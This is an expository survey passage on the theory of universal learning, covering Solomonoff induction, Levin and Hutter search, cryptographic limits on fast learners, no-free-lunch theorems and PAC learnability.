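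Defenders of Solomonoff induction could restrict themselves to approximations that agree about which events are impossible. These would converge, but they would all rule out some of the same computable sequences in advance, which is the kind of assumption Solomonoff's method was supposed to avoid. The remaining option is to insist on the uncomputable original, which nobody can use.

One objection is that someone could adopt the uncomputable mixture as their real opinion and use a computable approximation only as a tool for working out roughly what it implies. Neth replies that it is unclear how a person or a machine could hold such an opinion, since physical systems can probably represent and act on only computable probabilities.

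If two approximations are both mixtures that include the true source, the regret bound applies to both, and both converge to the truth. They can disagree permanently only when at least one omits the true source, so the dilemma doesn't show that approximations will usually disagree. A practical learner may never encounter a source it omits, but then its success depends on its particular list of sources, and the theorems about the universal mixture don't explain it.

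### Letting the data choose the machine

If no universal machine is the natural one, perhaps a learner could use all of them and adjust their weights as it sees data. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) defines such a learner. Its forecast is the weighted average of the machines' forecasts. After each training example, it multiplies each machine's weight by the probability that machine gave to the example.

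Young wanted to describe learning from a collection of separate texts. Ordinary Solomonoff induction can process the texts joined into one long string, but it may then learn from the order they happen to be in. In the hierarchical version, each machine treats the texts as independent, so their order makes no difference.

The regret bound applies here too. If the machine that matches the source of the texts starts with a weight of 2⁻²⁰, the learner's total loss over the collection is at most 20 bits more than that machine's. For a thousand texts, that is an average of at most 0.02 bits per text.

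Young also proves that the new method gives exactly the same class of starting probabilities as the old one, because every average of universal mixtures is a universal mixture, and every universal mixture is such an average. The hierarchy therefore doesn't solve the problem of choosing a machine. Someone must still choose the starting weights, and a bad choice can slow the learner just as a bad machine can. Young acknowledges this. The method also remains uncomputable, but it adds a precise account of how training data could shift a learner from one universal machine towards a better one.

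### Is it a method?

Sterkenburg concludes that Solomonoff induction fails both requirements behind Putnam's argument. It is not computable, and the "possible methods" it matches include semi-measures that lose probability, which hardly anyone would choose as predictors. If we give up computability, the plain mixture of all computable sources is just as reliable and has ordinary probabilities. He thinks allowing programs that stall gains very little.

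He is equally sceptical of treating the ideal as a gold standard. Every computable approximation loses the universal reliability that made the ideal attractive, and the theory doesn't show which approximation is better in the short run. That leaves only the advice to consider as many hypotheses as possible, and he questions whether the mathematics was needed to reach it. He recommends studying the biases of actual learners instead, to find out which kinds of data those biases suit.

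Ebtekar and colleagues accept that the method is uncomputable and that simplicity depends on a language. They stop looking for a neutral language and give the universal machine a second read-only tape, q, which holds all the information the learner already has access to, such as its storage and the World Wide Web. A program can then use a short command to fetch a long text on q, such as *Hamlet*, instead of spelling it out. They call the machine together with its tape an information vantage point, and the resulting mixture, M^q, gives more weight to whatever is easy to reach from there.

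Their main theorem concerns a rival predictor with code p. Write M^{p,q} for the mixture that can read both p and q. The information that p holds about the data x, beyond what is in q, is

I(p : x) = log₂ [M^{p,q}(x) / M^q(x)].

I(p : x) is the number of bits the mixture would save on x if it could also read the rival's code. The theorem is that the mixture's regret relative to the rival is at most I(p : x) plus a constant. A universal machine that can read p can also run it, so M^{p,q}(x) is at least a fixed fraction of the probability the rival gives x. Dividing both sides by M^q(x) and taking logarithms proves the bound.

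The older bound used the length of the rival's program. If that program includes a million random bits unrelated to the data, the older bound allows a regret of a million bits, whereas the new one may be close to zero. A rival whose code contains next year's sports results could beat the mixture by a wide margin, but nobody can write that program today.

Under the theorem, any advantage the rival has counts as information, even if the rival was merely lucky, so the result may seem true by definition. A second theorem limits how much information the rival is likely to have. Suppose that a program of r bits, with access to q and unlimited coin tosses, writes the rival's code. On average, the code will hold at most r bits of information about the data, plus a constant. It can hold more by luck, but the proof implies that the chance of exceeding this limit by ten bits is less than one in a thousand.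 So no short procedure for inventing predictors can be expected to do much better than M^q.

Sterkenburg found no reason to prefer one universal mixture to another, but this gives one. A gruesome machine such as V matters less, because q already contains ordinary programming languages, and a short reference is enough to use one. But the choice of machine still matters, because the constants in both theorems depend on U. The arrangement of q also affects which items have short addresses. Ebtekar and colleagues note that a library of every possible book would be useless, because the directions to a book would be as long as the book.

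The two sides agree on the theorems. Ebtekar and colleagues accept that every computable predictor can have unlimited regret relative to some computable rival, and they offer M^q as a standard for measuring real learners, not as a program. They also argue that current AI systems roughly approximate it, which is an empirical question. Sterkenburg's conclusion matters more to someone who wants to build a learning machine, because the machine will have to be computable and neither theorem about M^q applies to a computable substitute.

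The vantage point does suggest one practical step for the builder, which is to give the machine access to as much relevant information as possible. In this framework, the original Solomonoff induction has a blank second tape, rather like Turing's notebook with "lots of blank sheets". Even with unlimited computing time, a learner that starts this way can fall behind one that starts with an encyclopaedia, by up to about as many bits as the encyclopaedia holds about the data.

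## Can a universal learner be made fast enough to run?

Several computable learners have been proved to do nearly as well as any rival, but each takes far too long or needs far too many examples. Turing wrote in 1950 that, "considerations of speed apart", one digital computer can do the work of all the others. For learning, speed matters a great deal. If modern cryptography is secure, no fast learner can succeed on every pattern that a fast program can produce, even if it can request any examples.

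### A share of the time for every program

In 1973 Leonid Levin described a way to solve a problem almost as fast as the best program for it, without knowing which program that is. It works when answers are easy to check. For example, finding the two prime factors of a large number is hard, but anyone can check a proposed pair by multiplying them.

Turing had described intellectual work as mainly search. A search that tries programs one after another gets stuck at the first one that never finishes, so Levin's universal search runs them all side by side. Each program p gets a fraction 2^−l(p) of the computer's time, where l(p) is its length in bits, so a 3-bit program gets an eighth of the time and a 10-bit program about a thousandth. Like Solomonoff's weights, the fractions add up to at most 1. The search checks each answer a program prints and stops at the first correct one.

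Suppose that p alone would take t seconds to find an answer and check it. Within the search it takes at most

2^l(p) × t

seconds, as Hutter (2002) explains in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*. The search needs no parallel hardware. It can set a time budget T, run each program for up to 2^−l(p) × T steps, and start again with twice the budget if nothing has worked. The restarts make it at most four times slower.

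If the best program is 40 bits long, the length of five typed characters, and takes a millisecond to run, the search can take 2⁴⁰ milliseconds, or about 35 years. For a 50-bit program, the search can take about 36,000 years.

The factor 2^l(p) is the same for small problems and large ones. Complexity theorists usually ignore such constants because they study how running time grows with the size of the problem, and by that standard universal search is as good as the best program. Schmidhuber, in *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*, quotes a joke of Levin's: "Only math nerds would consider 2^500 finite." The constant still multiplies every running time, so a larger problem that takes the 40-bit program a minute can take the search two million years.

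Sharing time among programs adds little computation when there are few to choose from. A designer who can't decide between two search methods can give each half of the time, and the search will take at most twice as long as the faster method alone. Reports of larger successes differ on how hard the problems were. *An effective Procedure for Speeding up Algorithms*, an earlier version of Hutter's paper, mentions that people had used Levin search on "rather difficult machine learning problems". Schmidhuber, who took part in such experiments, calls the problems toys and adds that some of the searches covered only a restricted set of programs.

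### Trading a large factor for a large delay

Universal search is a poor way to multiply two tables of numbers (matrices), because checking a product takes about as long as the best known way of computing it, and the search has to check a great many. Hutter's algorithm needs no checking of answers. It starts from an exact specification of the problem, such as a slow program that is known to be correct, and divides its time among three processes:

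- One process gets 10 per cent of the time. It goes through all possible proofs in a formal system, looking for a proof that some program always gives the same answers as the slow one and keeps within a stated time limit.
- Another gets 10 per cent and works out what those limits are for the input in question.
- The last gets 80 per cent and runs whichever program has the lowest limit so far.

Let t(x) be the proved time limit of any such program on input x, and b(x) the time it takes to calculate that limit. Hutter proves that the whole algorithm takes at most

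5 t(x) + d b(x) + c,

where the constants c and d depend on the program but not on x. The usual way of multiplying two n × n matrices takes about 2n³ steps. If some undiscovered method takes only about n² log n steps, and a proof of this exists, Hutter's algorithm is already at most about five times slower than that method on large enough matrices. It ignores programs without proofs because for some problems there is no fastest program, only an endless series of faster and faster ones.

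The method is slow because of c, which grows as 2 to the length of the proof. Even if the proof takes only 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters, c is more than 10³⁰⁰ steps. Hutter calls his bounds on the constants "tremendous", and the earlier version of the paper suggests that replacing the blind search through all proofs with a good theorem-prover might bring the method closer to practical use. Schmidhuber thinks that both Levin's search and Hutter's may count as academic exercises.

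The algorithm would also do little to help someone design a learner. It could speed up a predictor that somebody has already defined, but the designer would still have to decide which predictor to define.

### Reusing earlier solutions

Both methods start afresh with each problem. Turing had hoped that a machine would use what it had learned to learn more, and Schmidhuber's optimal ordered problem solver, a version of universal search, tries to do this. It receives a series of tasks and permanently stores the program that solves each one. On a new task, it spends half its time on programs that extend the most recent successful program and half on programs written from scratch, which may still copy and edit stored ones. If the old solutions don't help, the search takes only about twice as long as it would have without them.

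A program can also change the probabilities of the instructions that follow it, so useful stored code can alter how the solver searches.

Schmidhuber tested his solver on 60 tasks in a row. The first 30 were to print k ones followed by k twos, for k from 1 to 30, using a single program that works for every k. This took about 0.3 days on a personal computer. The other 30 were the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With k disks the shortest solution has 2ᵏ − 1 moves, which is more than a billion for 30 disks. Within a few more days the solver found a program that handles every size up to 30. Schmidhuber reports that other planning and learning programs tended to fail on much smaller stacks.

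The solver searched for a short program that calls itself, not through a billion moves, and the first 30 tasks had given it practice with such programs. Reusing part of its earlier solution made the search about 1,000 times faster. In Levin's bound, that speedup is equivalent to shortening the program by only about ten bits, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Much of the result also came from the teacher, Schmidhuber, who chose the order of the tasks and supplied some instructions designed for them.

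Achille and Soatto (2025) prove in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* that past experience can speed up a search of this kind by a factor of at most 2ᴵ, where I is the number of bits of information that the past data hold about the solution. If the data hold 60 bits about a 100-bit solution, the factor in Levin's bound can fall from 2¹⁰⁰ to 2⁴⁰. They also prove that this information can't exceed the complexity of the process that produces both the data and the new task. Experience with a very simple source of tasks therefore saves little time. A search would find the regularities of such a source fairly quickly without any experience.

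Their theorems apply when a solver can check its answers. They acknowledge that most real problems also involve uncertainty that only data can reduce.

### A learner that eventually matches every other

A forecast about new data can't be checked in advance, but a learner can estimate how good a predictor is by testing it on examples that were not used to make it. Nakkiran (2021), in *Turing-Universal Learners with Optimal Scaling Laws*, uses this to turn universal search into a learner. The data are n labelled examples, such as messages marked as spam or not spam, drawn independently from one unknown source. The learner works as follows:

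1. It lists the first log n Turing machines, where log is the natural logarithm.
2. It runs each machine on 99 per cent of the examples, for at most T(n) steps, and treats whatever the machine prints as a predictor.
3. It measures each predictor's errors on the remaining 1 per cent and outputs the best one.

Let G(n) be the average error of any rival learner that keeps within the same time limit. Once n is large enough for the list to include the rival, the universal learner's average error is at most

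G(0.99n) + 15 √(log log n / n).

The first term arises because the rival now trains on slightly fewer examples. The second accounts for the chance of choosing a worse candidate by bad luck, and it is small because there are few candidates. The learner takes only slightly longer than T(n).

In practice, a learner's error often falls in proportion to n^−α for some α, a pattern researchers call a scaling law. If α is 1/4, halving the error takes 16 times as many examples. Nakkiran's learner eventually matches the best scaling law that any learner within the time limit can achieve, if α is less than 1/2. For larger α, the second term shrinks more slowly than the rival's error, so the guarantee is weaker.

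With a million examples, log n is about 13.8, so the learner tries 13 machines. Its average error will be within three percentage points of the best of them, but 13 of the simplest Turing machines are unlikely to include a good learner. To reach machine number k, it needs eᵏ examples:

| Machine number | Examples needed |
|---|---|
| 10 | 22,000 |
| 20 | 490 million |
| 50 | 5 × 10²¹ |
| 100 | 3 × 10⁴³ |
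| 1,000 | 2 × 10⁴³⁴ |

More than a thousand programs are shorter than ten bits, so even a ten-bit program comes after the last row of the table. Nakkiran points out that, with enough data, the learner would reach the exact weights of GPT-3, a large language model, and any learning method people may invent by 2035. He stresses that the algorithm is "far from practical" and presents it as a warning about theorems that hold only for large enough n.

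The learner needs eᵏ examples to reach machine k because it saves time by trying only log n machines. If it tried n machines instead, it would reach machine k after only k examples, and 1 per cent of the examples would still be enough to choose among the machines reliably when n is large. But it would take n times as long as a single machine, rather than log n times. Even then, a 40-bit program would be at about position one trillion on the list. The designer can reduce the number of examples needed by putting promising learners near the front, which is an inductive bias.

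### Easy to compute and hard to learn

Nakkiran's theorem guarantees only that the universal learner will match the best learner within the time limit, and no fast learner can predict the output of a secure pseudorandom generator. Cryptographers also use pseudorandom functions, which anyone with the secret key can compute quickly. Without the key, no fast program can tell such a function from one whose values were all chosen by coin toss, even if the program can choose the inputs.

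In the 1980s Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali showed how to build a pseudorandom function from any secure pseudorandom generator. Suppose the generator turns 128 bits into 256. To compute the function on a 128-bit input, their method runs the generator on the key and keeps the left half of the output if the first input bit is 0, or the right half if it is 1. It then runs the generator on that half, uses the second bit to choose again, and continues through the remaining bits. The first bit of the final string is the answer. The method can therefore compute any entry in a table of 2¹²⁸ answers with 128 runs of the generator.

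A fast learner for pseudorandom functions would break them. The proof in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) uses the learner as a test. Suppose that, after seeing some examples of a pseudorandom function, the learner can predict its values on new inputs correctly 55 per cent of the time. The learner is then given examples from an unknown function and tested on a thousand new inputs. If the function is pseudorandom, the learner will get about 550 right. If the function is truly random, the examples carry no information about its values on new inputs, so the learner will get about 500 right, give or take about 16. Counting the correct predictions therefore distinguishes the two kinds of function, which no fast program can do if the pseudorandom function is secure.

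More data would not help, because two hundred examples are almost certain to rule out every key but the right one. There are 2¹²⁸ possible keys, and a wrong key should agree with any given answer about half the time. The difficulty is finding the right key. A computer that tried a billion billion keys a second would need about ten trillion years to try them all, and if the function is secure, there is no fast way to find it.

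In 1989, Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant extended this kind of result to patterns that look much simpler. They showed that a fast learner for finite automata, which are machines with a fixed number of states and no tape, could be used to break the RSA cipher. The same is true of a fast learner for formulas built from "and", "or" and "not".

Turing had given an example of the same difficulty in 1950. He was replying to the argument that human behaviour follows no complete set of laws, which he said nobody could establish by observation. If observation could always reveal such laws where they exist, he wrote, it should be possible to watch a computer and learn to predict it within a reasonable time, "say a thousand years". But he had put a small program on the Manchester computer, using only 1,000 units of storage, that answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He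 defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict its answer to an untried number.

Someone who asked one question every two seconds for a thousand years would ask about 16 billion questions. These would cover roughly one in 600,000 of the possible sixteen-figure numbers, so a table of past replies would hardly ever help. Turing did not prove that the program was unpredictable, and a modern codebreaker might well defeat it. But the example has the main features of the later theory: a short program, an observer who can choose the questions, and a time limit on learning.

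### When would fast universal prediction be possible?

Solomonoff's mixture becomes computable if every program in it has a time limit. Whether anyone could compute it quickly depends on a problem about compression. The time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it within t steps. A computer can find this length by running every program shorter than the string for t steps, but that takes exponential time, and nobody has found a fast method. The study of how hard it is to measure complexity is called meta-complexity.

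Hirahara and Nanashima (2025), in *Complexity-Theoretic Universal Inductive Inference*, prove that a fast way to estimate time-bounded complexity would give a fast universal predictor. The predictor would work on any source whose program has s bits and runs for at most t steps, and would take time at most some fixed power of t. One version must know the sequence length in advance and needs a number of observations proportional to s/ε², where ε is the error allowed in each forecast. It may fail at a small fixed fraction of positions. For a 1,000-bit source and an error of 0.1, s/ε² is 100,000. Even a learner with unlimited time needs a number of observations proportional to s/ε², so in this setting a fast learner would need at most a constant factor more data.

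One way to predict from a mixture of programs is to draw programs at random, discard those whose output doesn't match the data, and see what the others print next. If the data are 1,000 patternless bits, finding a match takes around 2¹⁰⁰⁰ draws. Hirahara and Nanashima instead give the programs nearly all the past data as an input, much like the second tape that Ebtekar and colleagues added to Solomonoff's machine. The output then has to match only the last few bits. Matching ten bits takes a few thousand draws at most if the constants are small.

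This shortcut could make the forecasts worse, since a program no longer has to account for the older data. But Hirahara and Nanashima prove, without any unproven assumption, that it can forecast the next bit whenever some fast algorithm can. They define a family of predictors, one for each accuracy and each exponent in the limit on running time. If any fast algorithm predicts a source to a given accuracy, some member of the family does too. They also show that the sources fast algorithms can predict are exactly those whose output can be compressed piece by piece, within a time limit of this kind, to nearly the shortest possible average length. Like Levin's search, the method has a large hidden constant, and they say it may be too slow to be practical.

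Whether fast prediction is possible on average depends on cryptography. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse, as multiplying two large primes seems to be. In 1990, Levin and Russell Impagliazzo suggested that universal prediction is feasible if and only if no one-way functions exist. They published no proof, but Hirahara and Nanashima later proved this for the case where a short random program determines the source and the predictor has to succeed on most of the resulting data. Since pseudorandom generators and functions exist if and only if one-way functions do, fast universal prediction and secure encryption cannot both be possible.

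Goldberg and colleagues show that much weaker kinds of learning are also incompatible with cryptography. The hardest of the five tasks they compare is to forecast the next block of any sequence that a fast random program produces. The easiest is to predict yes-or-no answers slightly better than chance, on average over rules and inputs that fast programs choose. A fast method for any of the harder tasks would give one for the easiest, which would be enough to break every pseudorandom function.

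Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. A proof would also settle the P versus NP problem, which asks whether every problem with quickly checkable answers can be solved quickly. In 1995 Impagliazzo described five possible worlds, which differ in whether hard problems exist, whether typical cases are hard, and whether this hardness can support cryptography. Goldberg and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that it was still unknown which world is ours. The claim that no fast universal learner exists therefore remains a conjecture. The main evidence for it is that people have failed to break well-studied ciphers.

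In 1984 Levin proposed a measure of complexity that adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length, so that it roughly tracks how long universal search would take to find the program. Igor Oliveira proved in 2019 that no fast algorithm, even a randomized one, can compute a version of this measure for randomized programs. A fast way to compute the measure would give a fast learner for small circuits, but the existence of that learner implies that the measure is hard to compute, which is a contradiction. The result doesn't show that one-way functions exist, and it is still unknown whether a fast algorithm can compute Levin's original measure.

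Even a slight improvement on brute force would make a much faster learner possible. Goldberg and colleagues describe a theorem by Oliveira and Rahul Santhanam about learners that may choose their own examples, for functions of n bits with evenly distributed inputs. If such a learner could learn all small circuits in slightly less than 2ⁿ steps, another would take only about 2 to the power n^0.01, or 2 to any other small power of n. The proof turns the problem into learning more complicated functions of far fewer bits, which even the slow learner can learn quickly.

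These results concern learners that must succeed on every small circuit or every fast source. Goldberg and colleagues see no conflict between these results and the success of practical machine learning, which deals with data that have more particular kinds of structure. Fast learners with full guarantees exist for some restricted classes, such as rules that compare a weighted sum of an input's features with a threshold.

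*Stringological sequence prediction I* (2026) gives fast predictors for highly repetitive sequences. One such sequence has a 1 at each position whose binary form contains an odd number of ones. It never settles into a repeating cycle, but a two-state machine can compute any bit from the digits of its position. When a sequence's complexity, by a suitable measure, grows slowly enough, some of these predictors take only slightly more time than it takes to read the data, and the number of mistakes they make grows no faster than a power of the logarithm of the sequence's length. They achieve this by exploiting only repetition, so they are not universal learners.

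## What can be learned from samples without assumptions?

Without assumptions, a sample supports no conclusion about cases outside it, even for a learner with unlimited computing time. The no-free-lunch theorems prove this limit. Researchers disagree about what the theorems mean for real learners, partly because learning theorists have also proved that some methods are sure to work.

### Counting the functions that fit

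Suppose a function gives each of n inputs one of k possible values, and a learner has seen its values on m of the inputs. Each of the other n − m inputs could have any of the k values, so kⁿ⁻ᵐ functions fit the data. For each possible value at a particular unseen input, kⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ of these functions have that value, because the remaining n − m − 1 unseen inputs can still have any value. Any guess about that input is therefore right for exactly 1/k of the functions that fit the data.

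Ebtekar and colleagues give an example with 19 inputs and 19 values, both numbered from 0 to 18. The learner sees that f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11, and has to predict f(0). About 288 quintillion functions (19¹⁶) fit these samples. For each possible value of f(0), about 15 quintillion of them (19¹⁵) have that value.

Most people would guess that f(x) = x, which makes f(0) zero. But another function also fits: the remainder when

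x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11)

is divided by 19. The product is zero at all three observed points, and at x = 0 the remainder is 9. We could object that this function comes from a large class, the 130,321 cubic polynomials, while f(x) = x comes from the 361 functions of the form ax + b. But the odd function also belongs to a class of 361, those of the form x³ − 4x² + ax + b. A general preference for polynomials of low degree would do badly on other functions that people find simple, such as one that is 0 for inputs up to 9 and 10 from there on.

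Testing on fresh data doesn't help either if the learner has no preference among the functions that fit its sample. Suppose it draws these functions at random until one also gives the right values on five more inputs. This takes about 2.5 million draws on average, and that function still has only a 1 in 19 chance of being right on each of the 11 remaining inputs.

### Averaging over all possible targets

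The American researcher David Wolpert proved a more general theorem in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (1996). He judged learners by their errors on inputs outside the training data. If every possible target counts equally, all learners have the same expected error, which is one half for yes-or-no questions.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate this with an example about oatmeal. On each of three mornings, a learner predicts whether breakfast will be tasty, knowing only how it was on earlier days. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible learners, because a learner needs a prediction for each of seven situations: no data, two possible records after one day, and four after two days. For any learner, each pattern of right and wrong predictions occurs in exactly one history. Every learner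 is therefore right on all three days in one history, on two days in three histories, on one day in three, and never in one, so across the eight histories, expecting tomorrow's breakfast to be like today's works no better than expecting the opposite.

In 1997, Wolpert and William Macready proved a similar theorem about search algorithms, which test one point after another to find a high or low value of a function. Averaged over all functions, every algorithm that never tests the same point twice does equally well. An algorithm that always heads uphill therefore finds low points as quickly, on average, as one that always heads downhill.

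The theorem about learning holds if all wrong answers count the same, but not if we score each answer by its squared distance from the correct value. In the example with 19 values, a learner that always guesses 9 has an average squared error of 30, while one that always guesses 0 has an average of 111.

The main example in Wolpert (2020), *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, is cross-validation, which tests several methods on data held back from training and picks the one with the fewest errors. Anti-cross-validation picks the one with the most errors. Averaged over all targets, the two procedures have the same error. Wolpert finds it hard to imagine a scientist who would prefer anti-cross-validation, but he adds that nobody has managed to write down the assumption about the world that makes cross-validation better.

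An obvious reply is that some targets are more likely than others. If all were equally likely, no amount of data would make one guess about an unseen case better than another, so Sterkenburg and Grünwald think the uniform average amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, describe exactly which sets of equally likely functions make all search algorithms perform equally well on average. They are the sets in which shuffling the inputs of any function gives another function in the set. A set of smooth functions doesn't meet this condition, because shuffling puts unrelated values next to each other. There are 256 yes-or-no functions of three bits and so 2²⁵⁶ sets of such functions. Only 512 of these sets meet the condition, because a set that does must contain all or none of the functions with a given number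 of yeses.

Wolpert says that he uses the uniform average as a tool and doesn't claim that it describes the world. He also points out that an uneven distribution might favour any learner, so showing that the real distribution is uneven doesn't support any particular method. He adds that the learners tie again when their results are averaged over all distributions. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that this second average needs a justification as much as the first, and that Wolpert has given none. They defend a weaker theorem that uses no average: for every learner that relies only on data, there is a situation in which it does badly and another such learner does well.

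### Can earlier problems supply the bias?

Ebtekar and colleagues show that the counting argument still applies when a learner meets many problems, as it usually does, and tries to discover from the early ones what kind of function to expect. Their example has 19¹⁹ possible functions, or about 2 × 10²⁴, which we can number. A series of problems is then itself a function, from each place in the series to the number of the correct answer there. After a thousand problems, the learner has seen a thousand values of this larger function. Among the series that match those values, equally many continue with each of the 19¹⁹ possible answers. Even if the answer was f(x) = x every time, the data alone give no reason to expect it again.

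Turing compared the structure of a child machine with hereditary material, which raises the question of whether evolution can supply a bias without assumptions. Ebtekar and colleagues test this with a toy model. Each creature in an infinite population computes one fixed function from birth. Every day brings one input, and only the creatures that answer with that number survive. After the inputs 4, 8 and 11, all the survivors fit the data in the example. If the population began with equal numbers of every function, only one creature in 19 survives the fourth day, just as on the first. Selection improves the odds only if the original population was uneven. They think a real population would be uneven, because simple mechanisms arise by chance more often than complicated ones. Solomonoff induction defines a bias of this kind.

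A procedure for choosing procedures has assumptions of its own. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) traces this regress to the philosopher David Hume, who argued in the 18th century that experience cannot justify the assumption that the future will resemble the past. People and machines can get better at new problems through practice without contradicting the theorem, but only if they already tend to treat new problems as similar to old ones.

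### Sample sizes fixed in advance

A learner can have a guarantee if it aims only to do about as well as the best hypothesis in some chosen class. The British computer scientist Leslie Valiant introduced a theory of this kind in 1984, now called PAC learning. An unknown source produces both the examples and the later new cases, each independently of the others. A class is PAC learnable if some learner, given at least m(ε, δ) examples, has an error rate within ε of the lowest in the class with probability at least 1 − δ. The sample size m(ε, δ) must be the same for every source.

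Finite classes of hypotheses are always learnable. The chance that a single hypothesis's true error rate exceeds its error rate on n examples by more than t is at most e^(−2nt²). With 20,000 examples and t = 0.024, that is about one in ten billion. Even if the learner can choose among 100 million hypotheses, the chance that any of them has a gap that large is below 1 per cent. The example comes from *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023), which gives a looser limit on the gap of 3.4 percentage points.

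For infinite classes, the number that matters is the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. It is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. For example, rules that label numbers yes below some threshold and no above it can give a single number either label, but they can't label one number no and a larger one yes, so their VC dimension is 1. Rules that label numbers yes only between two limits can label two numbers in all four ways, but they can't label three numbers yes, no, yes in increasing order, so their VC dimension is 2.

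Anselm Blumer and colleagues proved in 1989 that, under some technical conditions, a class is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite. Sterkenburg (2022), in *On characterizations of learnability with computable learners*, calls this the fundamental theorem of PAC learning. When the dimension is finite, the learner only has to pick a hypothesis with the fewest errors on the sample.

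The proof that an infinite VC dimension prevents learning is another no-free-lunch argument. Suppose m examples were enough. Because the VC dimension is infinite, there are 2m inputs that the class can label in every way. Suppose these inputs are equally likely and are labelled by coin tosses. The class contains a perfect hypothesis for whatever labels come up. But the learner sees at most m of the inputs and is right only half the time on the others, so its average error is at least one quarter. Its expected error is therefore at least one quarter on at least one labelling. On that labelling, its error is at least one eighth with probability at least one seventh.

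The class of all computable classifiers, the yes-or-no functions that a program can compute, has infinite VC dimension, because a program can store any labels for any finite set of inputs in a table and answer no to every other input. Therefore, no learner can have a fixed sample size that works for every computable classifier. This result applies even to learners that no computer could run, whereas Putnam's theorem applies only to computable predictors.

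A finite VC dimension is little evidence that a class is a good choice, and Ebtekar and colleagues cite a simple proof. For any class and any fixed function, reversing every hypothesis's answer wherever the function outputs yes gives a new class with the same VC dimension. If the fixed function is a table of coin tosses, the threshold rules become rules that look patternless but are exactly as learnable as before. The theorem ensures that a hypothesis's performance on the sample is a fair guide to its later performance, but every hypothesis in the class may perform badly.

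Wolpert showed in 1996 that a small VC dimension, a large sample and few errors on that sample do not together imply that the error on unseen inputs is probably low. This is consistent with PAC learning, because the two results concern different probabilities. Suppose that coin tosses determine the labels of a vast number of inputs and the class contains only one hypothesis. The chance that it fits 100 different examples perfectly is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so such a misleading sample is very unlikely, as PAC learning guarantees. But if one does occur, the hypothesis will be wrong on about half of the unseen inputs. To conclude from a good fit that a hypothesis will probably do well on unseen inputs, we need to know how likely the various targets were before we saw the sample.

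### Guarantees without a fixed sample size

A learner for all computable classifiers is possible if the sample size may depend on the target. Give each hypothesis with an l-bit program a share 2⁻ˡ of the permitted chance of failure δ. Like Solomonoff's weights, the shares add up to at most the whole. With probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis then satisfies

true error ≤ sample error + √((l ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n),

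which is essentially the bound that Goldblum and colleagues use. To bring the last term down to five percentage points with 99 per cent confidence, a 1,000-bit program needs about 140,000 examples and a 10,000-bit program about 1.4 million. The learner can look for the program that makes the right-hand side smallest, and the program's length then tells it how far to trust the result. But nobody knows in advance how long the program will have to be.

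This search requires unlimited computing power because no algorithm can determine which programs always finish. David Soloveichik proved in 2008 that computable learners can also learn every computable classifier and determine when they have enough samples. He also proved that the number of samples they need must depend on the distribution of the inputs as well as on the target.

An even weaker guarantee is universal consistency, which means that on every source, the learner's error rate approaches the lowest that any rule could achieve as it sees more examples. The American statistician Charles Stone proved in 1977 that some simple learners have this property when each input is a fixed-length list of numbers. They classify an input by finding the k examples most similar to it and taking a majority vote of their labels, where k grows with the number of examples, but more slowly.

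If the inputs are finite strings of bits, memorising is enough. The learner gives each input the label it has most often seen with that input, and answers no to any input it hasn't seen. As the sample grows, the chance that the next input is new shrinks to zero, so the learner is universally consistent even if no program can compute the labels. This doesn't conflict with Putnam's theorem, because the source here keeps producing inputs that the learner has already seen. The chance that the next input is new is roughly the fraction of the sample made up of inputs that have occurred exactly once, an estimate that Turing found during the war and Good published in 1953.

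A learner that never generalises can therefore satisfy the definition, though its progress may be extremely slow. Suppose that half of the probability is spread over ten inputs, a quarter over a million, an eighth over a trillion, and so on, with labels chosen by coin toss. After a thousand examples, the memoriser has stored the labels of the first ten inputs and almost none of the rest, so its error rate is about a quarter. After a billion examples, the error rate is still about an eighth. Larger groups would make progress even slower.

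More sophisticated learners cannot avoid this. In 1982 Luc Devroye proved that for any learner and any sequence of numbers that starts no higher than 1/16 and falls to zero, there is a source on which the learner's expected error never drops below the sequence, even though some rule predicts that source perfectly. So a proof that a learner is universally consistent doesn't show how well it will do after any given number of examples.

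### Do the theorems rule out general learners?

Edmonds and Gershenson (2012), in *Learning, Social Intelligence and the Turing Test*, conclude from the no-free-lunch theorems that general intelligence does not exist, since every algorithm has blind spots where another does better. The theorems do imply blind spots, but they rule out general intelligence only if "general" covers every conceivable target, and almost all conceivable targets have no pattern. For example, there are 2^1,048,576 yes-or-no functions of 20-bit inputs but fewer than 2^1,000,000 programs shorter than a million bits, so fewer than one function in 2^48,000 has a program that short.

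Goldblum and colleagues argue that the data people collect are quite different from randomly labeled data. They used trained neural networks to compress the labels in collections of tables and images. If a network predicts the labels well, storing the network and a list of corrections can take less space than storing the labels. The probability that random labels can be compressed by 100 bits or more is at most 2⁻⁹⁹, so even a modest saving is strong evidence that the labels are not random. The networks compressed the labels of most of the tables, and of two standard image collections, by far more than would be likely by chance.

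They also rearranged tables of data on advertising clicks and airline delays into images, then trained a small network designed for images on the result. It predicted well, even though neighbouring pixels were unrelated. Goldblum and colleagues conclude that one learner can work in many fields if it can represent a wide range of functions and is biased towards simple ones. In their view, the no-free-lunch theorems should play no part in debates about how to design learners.

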